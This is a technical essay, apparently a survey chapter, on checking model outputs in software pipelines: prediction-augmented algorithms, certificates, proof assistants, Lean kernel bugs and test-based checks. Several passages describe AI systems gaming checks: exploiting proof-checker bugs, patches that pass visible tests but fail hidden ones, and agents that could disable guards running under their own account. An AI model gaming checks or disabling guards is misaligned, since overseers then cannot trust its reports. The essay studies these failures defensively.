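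The Metropolis–Hastings method, which statisticians have used for decades to sample from complicated distributions, also uses an acceptance rule to correct proposals, which can come from a model. Its guarantee is weaker because the samples follow the right distribution only in the long run, and only if the proposals can eventually reach every region that matters. If the proposals are poor, a run of ordinary length may be far too short and give wrong answers that look fine.

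### Limiting the loss

A step that is always right but sometimes takes a thousand times as long is hard to use, so it helps to know the most harm a bad prediction can do. The theory of *algorithms with predictions* studies this. It measures an algorithm by its *competitive ratio*, which is the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost that someone who knew the future could have achieved. This ratio is called *consistency* when the prediction is perfect and *robustness* when the prediction may be arbitrarily bad. Lower is better for both.

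The standard example is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent or 100 to buy, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Someone who rents for 100 days and then buys never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. If a model predicts the length of the season, a skier who trusts it completely pays the minimum when the prediction is right. But if the model predicts a short season and the season lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and the excess keeps growing without limit as the season gets longer.

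Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the model. If the model predicts more than 100 days of skiing, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 in the first case and day 200 in the second.

| Prediction | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
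| Over 100 days | Over 100 days (right) | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Over 100 days | 50 days (wrong) | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| At most 100 days | At most 100 days (right) | Rent only | Same rent | 1 |
| At most 100 days | 200 days or more (wrong) | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The table shows the most expensive wrong predictions, so the skier pays at most about 1.5 times the minimum when the prediction is right and about 3 times when it is wrong. In general, these limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 they become 1.1 and 11, so the skier saves a little more when the prediction is right but risks paying far more when it is wrong.

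A cleverer schedule doesn't avoid this trade. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the advice may come from an adversary. It improves the strategy slightly by buying on day 100 instead of day 200 after a prediction of a short season, which gives ratios of exactly 1.49 and 2.98. It then proves that no strategy can do better without randomness. In a season of 150 days the minimum is 100, so a strategy that pays at most 1.49 times the minimum when its advice is right can pay at most 149, and must buy by day 50. If it gets the same advice in a season that ends on the day it buys, and that day is day 50, it pays 149 when the minimum was 50, a ratio of 2.98. If it buys earlier, the ratio is higher. The argument holds however detailed the advice is. A strategy that randomises its purchase date can do better on average.

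Researchers used to design such algorithms one problem at a time. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for converting almost any existing algorithm of this kind. At each decision, the new algorithm follows the model's suggestion with probability τ and otherwise does what the old algorithm would have done. The paper applies the method to caching, where a computer must choose which items to keep in a small fast memory and the aim is to minimize the number of times it needs an item that isn't there. With room for 100 items and τ = 0.5, the paper's formulas give a consistency of 4 and a robustness of about 20.7. The same formulas guarantee about 10.4 if the algorithm ignores the model, so good suggestions cut the guaranteed ratio by more than half and bad ones about double it. The analysis treats errors as independent random events, whereas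 real models tend to make their mistakes in clusters.

Production systems seldom have such proofs, and their engineers instead limit losses by monitoring performance. Tian describes a SQL Server feature that returns to the last good plan when a query becomes slower. *Real-time SQL Plan Management in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Ziauddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that compares the past performance of a query's plans. Such measures stop a loss from recurring but do not prevent the first one. Databricks is more cautious and changes a plan only when past runs indicate that the change will help, never as an experiment. Even so, the 2.5-fold slowdown in its trial is only the worst observed, not a guaranteed limit.

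Better predictions don't always improve performance, either. Nakandala and colleagues describe replacing an optimiser's estimates with true row counts wherever past runs supply them, which fails badly in practice. Optimisers tend to underestimate row counts, so a plan with true counts appears to need more work than one with estimates, and the optimiser keeps choosing the plans for which it has the fewest true counts.

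### When "only suboptimal" is wrong

People often call a step performance-only because they have thought about the answer but not about everything else the pipeline must do.

The most common oversight is to ignore a limit on time or memory. Databricks chooses between two join methods, one of which copies a table to every machine. Both methods give the same answer in principle, but if the table is too large, copying it can exhaust the machines' memory and crash them, so the query returns no answer. Weng and colleagues similarly rule out training their model on live queries, because a half-trained model might choose a disastrously slow plan on machines that many customers share. Trofin and colleagues put a hard cap on how much the code may grow during inlining, because later parts of the compiler could need a great deal of computation to process code that is correct but bloated.

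Engineers can find this problem by taking the model out, forcing the worst options on the menu, and measuring time and memory against the real limits. Average speed will not reveal it. If an option breaks a limit, they can remove it from the menu. Microsoft did this in SCOPE, its internal system for very large queries, by forbidding plans that pair every row of one table with every row of another. Another remedy is a timeout that leaves enough time for the fallback to finish. If an answer is due in 10 seconds and the fallback needs up to 4, the pipeline must abandon the model's choice after 6.

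Sometimes quality is part of the requirement. A compiled program that is 5% too large wastes a little space on a laptop, but it may not fit on a device with a fixed amount of memory. The problem is easier to miss with rankings. The order of search results doesn't matter to a program that reads all of them, but it determines which documents a lawyer reads if she opens only the first 20 of 5,000. A designer can detect such cases by asking whoever receives the result whether they would ever reject a correct one for being too slow, too big or too poor, and whether they always use all of it. If they would reject a correct result, or don't always use all of it, the specification lacks a condition. The pipeline can often check that condition directly, for example by measuring the compiled program's size before it ships.

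A model may also expose bugs in trusted code. Engineers have tested a compiler mostly on the choices that its old heuristic made, and a model may combine choices in ways that nobody has tried. Published examples from compilers and query planners seem scarce, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Speculative decoding provides a clear case, though the fault there was in the correcting code itself and not in an unusual choice. *Batch speculative decoding Done right* (2025) tested two public programs that apply the method to several texts at once. With more than one text, both produced corrupted output, such as endlessly repeated tokens, even though the method is mathematically guaranteed not to change the output.

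A good test is to replace the model with a random chooser, run the pipeline many times on the same inputs, and compare the results. If every choice is correct, the results should agree, so a disagreement points to a bug even when nobody knows the right answer. Random choices also test options that a well-trained model rarely picks. Some differences are harmless, however. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, the documentation of a popular program for running language models, warns that rounding and the number of texts processed together can change the output slightly. In databases, a query that asks for any ten rows may correctly return a different ten under each plan, and if the user expected the same ten every time, the fault is in the query.

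Finally, a discarded guess can leave traces. Speculative decoding takes its name and idea from processors, which guess what a program will do next, start on it early, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. For decades engineers treated these guesses as affecting only speed. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit them. An attacker makes the processor guess wrongly and briefly handle secret data. The processor discards the result, but the work has changed which data sit in its fast memory, and the attacker can work out the secret by timing later reads. Every program still computes the right answer, but the secret data are no longer confidential.

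Language models have a milder version of the problem. When a service sends text as the model writes it, the size of each encrypted packet can reveal how many guesses the target model just accepted, a number that depends on the text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that an eavesdropper can use this pattern to identify prompts with more than 50% accuracy, even when the service pads every token to the same length.

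A designer can look for traces by running the same task with good and bad guesses and comparing everything an outsider could observe, including response times, packet sizes, memory use, logs and bills. If any of these vary with private data, the step is not performance-only in a pipeline that must keep that data secret. The comparison should also cover effects outside the pipeline, because an agent that saves time by starting on its likely next action can safely discard a draft but can't take back an email it has sent.

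## Steps whose output can be checked exactly

Multiplying two proposed factors of a number checks them exactly, but few tasks have outputs that are as easy to check. Often the output alone doesn't contain enough information for a quick check, so the component has to supply a certificate with it.

### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* takes an input x and returns an output y together with a *witness* w, which is another name for a certificate. A checker reads all three and accepts or rejects. Let φ(x) be the condition that the input must meet, ψ(x, y) the specification, and W(x, y, w) the statement that w is a valid witness for y. Alkassar and colleagues ask for two proofs before anyone relies on the checker:

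1. If φ(x) and W(x, y, w) hold, then ψ(x, y) holds. This is a piece of mathematics and involves no program.
2. Whenever φ(x) holds, the checker halts, accepts if W(x, y, w) holds, and rejects if it doesn't.

One example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198, a component might answer 18 and supply the witness 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. If the component answered 6, which also divides both numbers, no witness would pass the check, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

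Neither proof depends on how the component found its answer, so the same checker works for Euclid's method and for a language model. No one has to prove that the component will always supply a valid witness. If it doesn't, the checker rejects the output and the pipeline uses its fallback. A rejection doesn't show that the answer was wrong, since a right answer with a faulty witness is also rejected.

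### Solutions, and claims that there is no solution

Some outputs can be checked without trusting whatever produced them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. For functions built from polynomials, the conjecture implies that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, no two inputs give the same output. Alpöge's counterexample is a function of three variables whose determinant is always −2 and that sends several inputs to one output. To check it, a mathematician calculates the determinant and evaluates the function at those inputs. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the function fits into a single social-media post, and other mathematicians verified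 it easily.

If the conjecture had been true, finding functions that satisfied it would not have proved it, however many were found. The same problem arises whenever a component outputs a claim that no solution exists or that its solution is the best, because both claims are about all the possibilities that the output doesn't show.

Suppose ten people want to form as many two-person teams as possible, and only people who know each other can team up. They are three families of three and a neighbour who knows one person in each family. A model proposes four teams. A program can easily confirm that these four are allowed, but not that five are impossible. The division of the people into the three families and the neighbour is a certificate that five are impossible. Each family contains at most one team, and any other team includes the neighbour, who can join only one. The maximum is therefore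 3 + 1 = 4.

This is the matching problem from the LEDA library, and Abdulaziz and colleagues give the general rule. The certificate assigns a number to every person. Each pair who know each other must either include someone numbered 1 or share the same number, 2 or higher. If nᵢ people have the number i, then no set of teams is larger than

n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the largest possible set of teams, there is always a numbering that makes this bound exact, so a right answer never lacks a certificate.

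Many security and engineering analyses end in a negative answer of this sort, such as "no attack path exists". They often rely on a *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. If the solver finds values, anyone can check them. If it answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values work, there is nothing to inspect without a certificate. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables, x and y, each of which is true or false, and four conditions (*clauses*):

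1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps, and each one names the earlier lines to use, in order.

| Step | New line | Lines to use | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Sets x to false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, which breaks line 2. So x must be true. |
| 6 | Contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | Line 5 makes x true. Line 3 then forces y to be true, which breaks line 4. So no values work. |

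Here the checker could simply have tried all four combinations, but a problem with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The certificate spares it any search, because it only follows the listed lines and confirms that they end in a conflict. Suppose a faulty solver claims that the first three clauses alone are unsatisfiable. Step 5 still works, but at step 6 lines 5 and 3 make both variables true and nothing breaks, so the checker rejects the certificate. (And rightly, since x and y both true satisfies all three.)

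Certificates for negative answers can be enormous. Some in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes. The checker can still be simple, because each step is as easy to check as the two above.

### A check with a known chance of error

Sometimes a random test can replace a certificate. Suppose a component outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if they differ. This takes three matrix-by-column products, or about 3n² multiplications.

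For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the component returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With the column r = (0, 1), the checker computes A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), and rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s expose it.

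A wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of (AB − C)r by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. The probability that a wrong product passes k independent tests is therefore at most 1/2ᵏ. For n = 1,000, twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion and miss a wrong product less than once in 900,000 times.

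This checker is not strictly sound, but the limit on its chance of error holds for every wrong product, whatever kind of mistake the model tends to make. More tests can make that limit as low as needed. An ordinary partial check has no such limit. The checker must choose r after the component has fixed C, or C could be built to pass. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when C is right.

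### Rewritten programs and queries

When a model rewrites a program to make it faster, an *equivalence checker* compares the two versions and either proves that they always give the same output or finds an input on which they differ. For compilers, this is called *translation validation*. It checks each rewrite separately, so nobody needs to prove anything about the component that made the rewrite.

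Even here, "equivalent" needs a careful definition, because some operations, such as dividing by zero, have *undefined behaviour*, meaning the language allows the program to do anything. A rewrite is correct if it gives the same defined result as the original wherever the original has one. Replacing x/x with 1 is correct, because the two differ only when x is 0, where the original is undefined. The reverse is wrong, because it introduces a division by zero when x is 0.

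Alive2, the standard tool for the LLVM compiler framework, checks this condition automatically, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes using it to check small rewrites proposed by a language model. Another tool estimates whether a rewrite is also faster. A step that relies on Alive2 is only partly checked when the code has loops, because Alive2 writes out a fixed number of repetitions. If it checks eight, it misses a fault that first appears on the ninth. It also checks only one size of number at a time, and some checks time out.

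Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, get past these limits by having a language model write a proof. Ordinary code turns the two program versions into a theorem and fills in the routine parts. The model then tries to complete the proof and, in parallel, looks for a counterexample. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checks whether either attempt succeeds. In tests, the system proved all 74 valid rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 validated 20 of the 30 valid rewrites that were within its scope.

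A proof counts in this system only if Lean accepts it, it contains no placeholder for a missing part, it uses only the standard axioms, and the theorem is exactly as the ordinary code wrote it. The last condition matters most when a model writes the proof, because a model that could reword the theorem could prove something easier.

Database queries raise a different difficulty, as an example in *Logos* (Ke, Li and Li, 2026) shows. A query from the forum software Discourse asks for up to 20 active users who belong to a certain group. The original looks each user up in the list of members, while the rewritten version joins the table of users to the table of memberships. If the memberships table listed somebody twice, the join would return that person twice, so the rewrite is correct only because the database does not allow duplicate memberships. Testing both queries on sample data could miss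 this dependence, since they give the same answer when the sample has no duplicates.

A test can also make equivalent queries look different. If 21 users qualify, the query may correctly return any 20 of them, so two equivalent queries can return different people. Ke and colleagues therefore compare the sets of results that each query is allowed to give. A language model writes a proof that the sets are equal, or that one query has a permitted result that the other lacks, and a proof checker determines whether the proof is valid. The system settled 86.9% of 389 pairs of queries, compared with 64.0% for the best earlier tool. For the other 13%, a database can keep running the original query, and the only loss is speed.

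*ReSequel* (Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm, 2026) compares a model's rewritten queries with the originals on a sample of the database, which takes less computation than a full check. Some workloads run up to 16 times faster, but the rewrites are only partly checked. If two queries differ because of a single row in a table of a million, a random 1% sample will miss that row 99 times in 100.

Equivalence checking can also work at a larger scale. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) cites earlier work that checked the compiled code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, against its 9,500 lines of source, one function at a time.

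### Proof assistants

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or models write proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Nothing else has to be trusted, including any model that wrote the proof. A bug in a surrounding tool should produce only an error message when the kernel rejects the proof.

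This division suits language models, which can write far more than anyone can read. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all those lines carefully, but readers need only the statement, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and the definitions it uses. A mathematician can rely on this result without relying on the model, just as with the Jacobian counterexample, which fits in a post.

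The kernel checks the formal statement, though, and a wrong formal statement can have a perfect proof.

### What a checked output costs

With a sound checker, the only cost of a model's errors is wasted effort, which is easy to calculate. Let g be the cost of generating one output, c the cost of checking it, and a the share of outputs that the checker accepts. A hundred attempts cost 100(g + c) and yield 100a accepted outputs, so each accepted output costs

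(g + c) / a.

If g = 1, c = 0.1 and a = 0.3, this is 1.1/0.3, or about 3.7. A model that is wrong 70% of the time therefore needs, on average, less than four times the resources of one attempt to produce an accepted output, and its accepted outputs are as reliable as a perfect model's.

Halving the cost of checking would lower the figure only to 3.5, whereas doubling the acceptance rate would halve it to 1.8. When checks cost little, it is therefore better to work on getting more outputs accepted. One way is to return the checker's counterexample to the model, as the system described in *Bound to be Complete* (2026) does with rewritten queries. Another is to supply routine parts ready-made, so that the model has less to do. On the rewrites that Liao and colleagues' system could prove both with and without such parts, having them cut the average cost by 88%. An incomplete checker also raises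 the cost, because it rejects some correct outputs and so lowers the acceptance rate.

The same figure also determines whether to use the model at all. If the pipeline tries the model once and uses a fallback of cost F when the checker rejects the output, the average cost is g + c + (1 − a)F. This is less than F, the cost of using the fallback alone, exactly when F is greater than (g + c)/a. In the example, the model is worth trying if the fallback costs more than 3.7.

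The average acceptance rate doesn't show whether retrying will help. A rate of 30% may mean that every task succeeds on three attempts in ten, or that three tasks in ten always succeed and the other seven never do. In the second case, retrying the seven uses another 7.7 units and gains nothing. A pipeline should therefore limit the number of attempts, and its designer should measure the acceptance rate, a, separately for first and later attempts.

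### Checking the solver behind a program verifier

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, tested how far this approach can go when AI agents do nearly all the work. He started with Verus, which checks Rust programs against specifications. Verus translates a program and its specification into logical queries, each testing whether something could go wrong, and accepts the program if a solver called z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. Verus therefore depends on z3, a large program in which other researchers had found dozens of bugs that could make it give wrong answers.

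The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, modified z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer and built checkers for the certificates. For most kinds of certificate they built two checkers, one in Isabelle, another proof assistant, with a proof that it is sound, and a faster one in Rust, verified with Verus. They wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, not counting the supporting tools. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which are about 2,500 lines each in Isabelle and Rust, but no person reviewed the code or proofs.

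The checkers certified all 3,726 answers that z3 gave while Verus verified 20 Rust packages. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and a separate process with only one checker handled the other 16. Three of the packages were the Rust checkers, so their verification no longer depends on z3 having been right.

Checking took about as long in total as the original verification, 1,345 seconds against 1,405, but the ratio varied widely between packages. For one package, checking took 545 seconds against 75, seven times as long, and for another it took little more than half as long as the verification. All the times come from one laptop that was doing other work. In terms of the cost rule, c was about equal to g overall, so certification roughly doubled the total time.

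The perfect score is weaker evidence about other people's programs, because the remaining 17 packages were Philipp's own tutorials and examples, and the agents had designed the certificate format around such code. Queries that use unsupported features, such as text strings, would get no certificate, which is safe but would lower the acceptance rate.

A certificate also proves that a query is unsatisfiable, but not that the query expresses what the program and specification mean. The agents therefore built another program to check the last stage of Verus's translation, and it accepted all 3,726 queries. The earlier stages must still be trusted, and Philipp knows of three bugs in them that let Verus accept false statements. None affects the certified results, because each certificate also passed a checker that doesn't rely on Verus.

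### When the checker itself is wrong

People sometimes wrongly claim that a checker is sound. While testing the new checkers against existing tools, Philipp found three widely used proof checkers that accepted proofs of false claims. One accepted a final step even though the lines that step listed led to no contradiction. Another misread a number in the input. Philipp also found five solvers, including z3, that gave wrong answers. The maintainers of two of the solvers had fixed most of the defects in their tools by 21 November 2026, three days after Philipp reported the defects.

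The fifth solver had a subtler fault. It ignored some of the commands in its input, so it solved a different problem and supplied a valid proof for that one. Philipp's own checker for such proofs correctly accepted the proof. The misread page in the factoring task was the same kind of fault.

Lean's kernel had a serious bug too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was worthless because the kernel had skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove anything. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on 28 July,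 and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day.

De Moura, Lean's creator, describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. It was also hard to trigger by accident, since the proof had to bypass the part of Lean that normally reads definitions. So the bug gives little reason to doubt theorems that mathematicians proved in the ordinary way. It is more worrying when a model writes the proof, because training or instructions that reward getting a proof accepted also reward finding such bugs.

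A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Lean's (2026) notes for the August release list several more, and in September Trail of Bits reported one that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Strong models may be one reason so many were found in a single summer, a suggestion de Moura attributes to a colleague. If so, more such bugs will probably be found in other checkers before they become rarer.

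Other bugs are in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026, is about a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. The agents proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The article's author had a Claude agent test the program on more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program. A damaged archive could also crash the part of the program that opens archive files, which no proof covered.

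### Remedies and how well they work

The most obvious remedy is to require a second, separately written checker to accept the output too. This works only if the two checkers don't share their mistakes. Lean has several independent kernels. One of them, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz "disproof" because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The wrong proof could pass both kernels only because each had a different bug, and the current nanoda would have rejected it. Another kernel, lean4lean, didn't help because its developers had copied the relevant part of the official kernel, including the bug.

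Lean's (2026) notes on the July fix advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well. The second kernel is optional in Lean's *Comparator*, the recommended tool for judging untrusted proofs. Anyone who accepts proofs from a model should probably treat that kernel as required.

In Philipp's study, a comparison of two checkers for one kind of certificate exposed six differences in how they read their input. The checkers then gave the same verdict in all 14,555 test cases. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the agents in the study ran the same model. Different proof tools verified the two checkers, which limits shared errors in the proofs, but nothing similar limits shared misunderstandings in the specifications or in the code that reads files.

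A *must-reject test* gives the checker an output that is known to be wrong and passes only if the checker rejects it. About 3,200 of Philipp's test cases were of this kind, and neither checker accepted any of the wrong outputs. The public site Lean Kernel Arena also uses such tests, and it reports how many bad proofs each kernel rejects and how many good ones it accepts. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* lists the results for that experimental kernel, which rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 good ones.

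Such tests cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) describes a checker for automatic tidying of programs in Scratch, a programming language for children. The checker passed all 274 of its own tests, but an independent audit by people who weren't testing one feature at a time then found eight wrong rewrites that it accepted. In one, the optimiser removed a costume that no character used. This renumbered the remaining costumes, and another character displayed a costume number on the screen. After Si and Zhang fixed all eight, the checker rejected all 4,278 deliberately spoiled rewrites. Most of these contained an extra, undeclared edit, so this test was less informative than the audit and is weak evidence about subtle cases like the costume.

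Philipp's experience was similar. Four of six independent reviews of the rules for checking Verus's translation found faults, although the agents' own program had reported complete success each time. The reviewers supplied a counterexample for each fault, and the agents turned each one into a must-reject test.

*Mutation testing* measures whether anyone would notice a fault in the checker. A program makes a small change to the checker's code, such as reversing a comparison, and the designer sees whether it causes an alarm. Philipp's project made 492 usable changes to verified code, and 396 of them (80%) failed when Verus rechecked the code. Most of the 96 that passed were harmless. For example, 32 only made the code reject more than it should, and 25 affected code whose output another part checks.

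A few changes were not caught, including five in the code that reports the verdict, which the proofs didn't cover. Six more changes that the agents made there by hand also passed, including one that made the checker print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The agents then extended the proofs to cover that code, and Verus caught all 23 changes of this type.

The last remedy is to list everything that remains trusted. Each program in Philipp's project has such a list, which includes the compilers, the file readers, the code that prints results and every place where a proof relies on an assumption, with a reason for each. A tool compares the list with the code and reports any differences. Philipp tested these arrangements by planting defects and recording which ones went undetected.

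| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong translation of a program into a query | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change that prints a false verdict | 3 | 3 |

The proved checkers stopped every planted defect they checked, but the ordinary code around them let most of the others through. After repairs, none of the planted defects passed, but Philipp had written the repairs with those defects in mind, so another variant might still get through. The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could in principle switch them off. A copy of this design should keep the specifications, the list and the final decision where the model cannot write.

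## Steps checked by tests, human reviewers or other models

Many useful outputs have no sound checker. No program can decide in general whether a bug fix does what users wanted, or whether a diagnosis fits a patient. The pipeline must then rely on a partial check, usually a set of tests, a human reviewer or a second model. All of these let some wrong outputs through, and the damage depends as much on how hard the task is as on how good the check is.

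### The arithmetic of a partial check

Let p be the share of the component's outputs that are right and f the false-accept rate, and suppose that right outputs always pass. Of all outputs, a share p is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The wrong share among accepted outputs is therefore

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 1%, the check catches 99 wrong outputs in every 100, and the formula gives these results.

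| Outputs that are right, p | Outputs that pass | Wrong share among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

The check is the same in every row. About one accepted output in 900 is wrong on a task that the model usually gets right, compared with about half on a task that it gets right once in a hundred tries. For the same reason, doctors who screen for a rare disease get mostly false alarms even with an accurate test.

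Real checks also reject some right outputs, so wrong outputs make up a larger share of those that pass. OpenAI says the tests in open-source projects can be too strict, because developers write them to validate one particular change. If half of the right outputs fail, the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises from 50% to 66% at p = 1%.

Retrying until an output passes, which was risky with the badly scanned invoices, causes most of its harm on hard tasks. Suppose a batch has 90 easy tasks, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which it gets right 1% of the time. Assume also that attempts are independent and f is still 1%.

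| Policy | Tasks with an accepted output | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81 | 0.2% |
| Up to three attempts | 90 | 0.4% |
| Retry until one passes | 100 | 5.1% |

Unlimited retrying finishes every task, but about a quarter of the outputs it adds over a single attempt are wrong. Nearly all of these errors come from the hard tasks, where the model produces 50 candidates on average before one passes. A limit of three attempts keeps most of the benefit. Recording the number of attempts is also useful, because an output that passed after 40 rejections deserves much less trust than one that passed on the first attempt.

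Researchers saw this effect before language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Long and Rinard of two programs that repaired software by trying many small changes until the tests passed. Wrong changes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When Long and Rinard let the programs search more widely and accept an early success, they found fewer correct repairs.

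### Pressure to pass

A check's false-accept rate changes when the component's mistakes change. Any process that favours outputs which pass the check will remove the mistakes the check catches and keep the ones it misses. Examples are training that rewards acceptance and a loop that returns each failure to the model for another try.

Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong and the check catches 99 of them. Training against the check then changes 90 of those 99. If all 90 become right, f, the share of wrong outputs that the check misses, rises from 1% to 10%. This does no harm, because still only one wrong output gets through. If instead 80 become right and the other 10 stay wrong but now pass the check, 11 wrong outputs get through and f is 55%. Accuracy still rises from 90% to 98%, and the pass rate rises too, so anyone who watches only those measures will not notice that more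 wrong outputs are getting through.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that falls between these cases. Two older models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for 449 programming tasks, then revised them against tests that a model had generated. The researchers kept other tests hidden until the end.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the visible tests, before revision | 229 | 176 |
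| Of these, fail the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Pass the visible tests, after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, fail the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision helped a little. The number of patches that passed everything rose by 8 for one model and 9 for the other, but the number that passed only the visible tests rose by 14 and 13, so most of the apparent gain was false. These results cover one revision method and two models, and other methods may do better or worse.

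A model can also do well on a check because its prompt contains the check's rules. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for writing car software. Its C code broke fewer coding rules than code engineers wrote and shipped, but the checkers looked only for patterns in the text, and the models had the same rules in their prompts. Zinovyeva and colleagues conclude that the scores reflected what the checkers measure rather than better code.

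The usual defence is to hide some of the tests from the model. Once a model has revised its work in response to a test, that test can still catch mistakes introduced later, but it no longer provides independent evidence that the work is correct. The final decision should therefore rest on tests whose content and results the model has never received. Someone other than the model should also decide when the tests run. Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers start the check themselves because they consider a check unreliable if the agent can skip it.

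### Tests

The best evidence on tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 problems, and 425 of its patches (85%) passed. For each of these, a language model acting as an auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' own fix would pass. It managed this for 134 patches, or 32% of those that had passed. (The paper gives 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 problems.)

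If all 134 patches are wrong and the original tests rejected no correct ones, then 209 of the 500 patches were wrong and the tests passed 134 of them, so f was 64%. A figure this high is plausible because a strong model seldom makes the mistakes that a simple test exposes, so a large part of its remaining mistakes are ones that tests miss.

A patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't always wrong, though. PatchDiff, an earlier audit that Wu and colleagues review, examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. It classified 22 as wrong and 4 as right, and could not classify the other 51. If only half of the 134 patches in Ma and colleagues' audit were wrong, f would still be 47%.

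The estimate depends on how thoroughly the patches are checked. PatchDiff covered 877 patches from three systems, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of these patches (8%) were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests, which then rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. It found that tests miss wrong patches because some never run the changed code, while others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. Code coverage of 100% rules out only the first problem.

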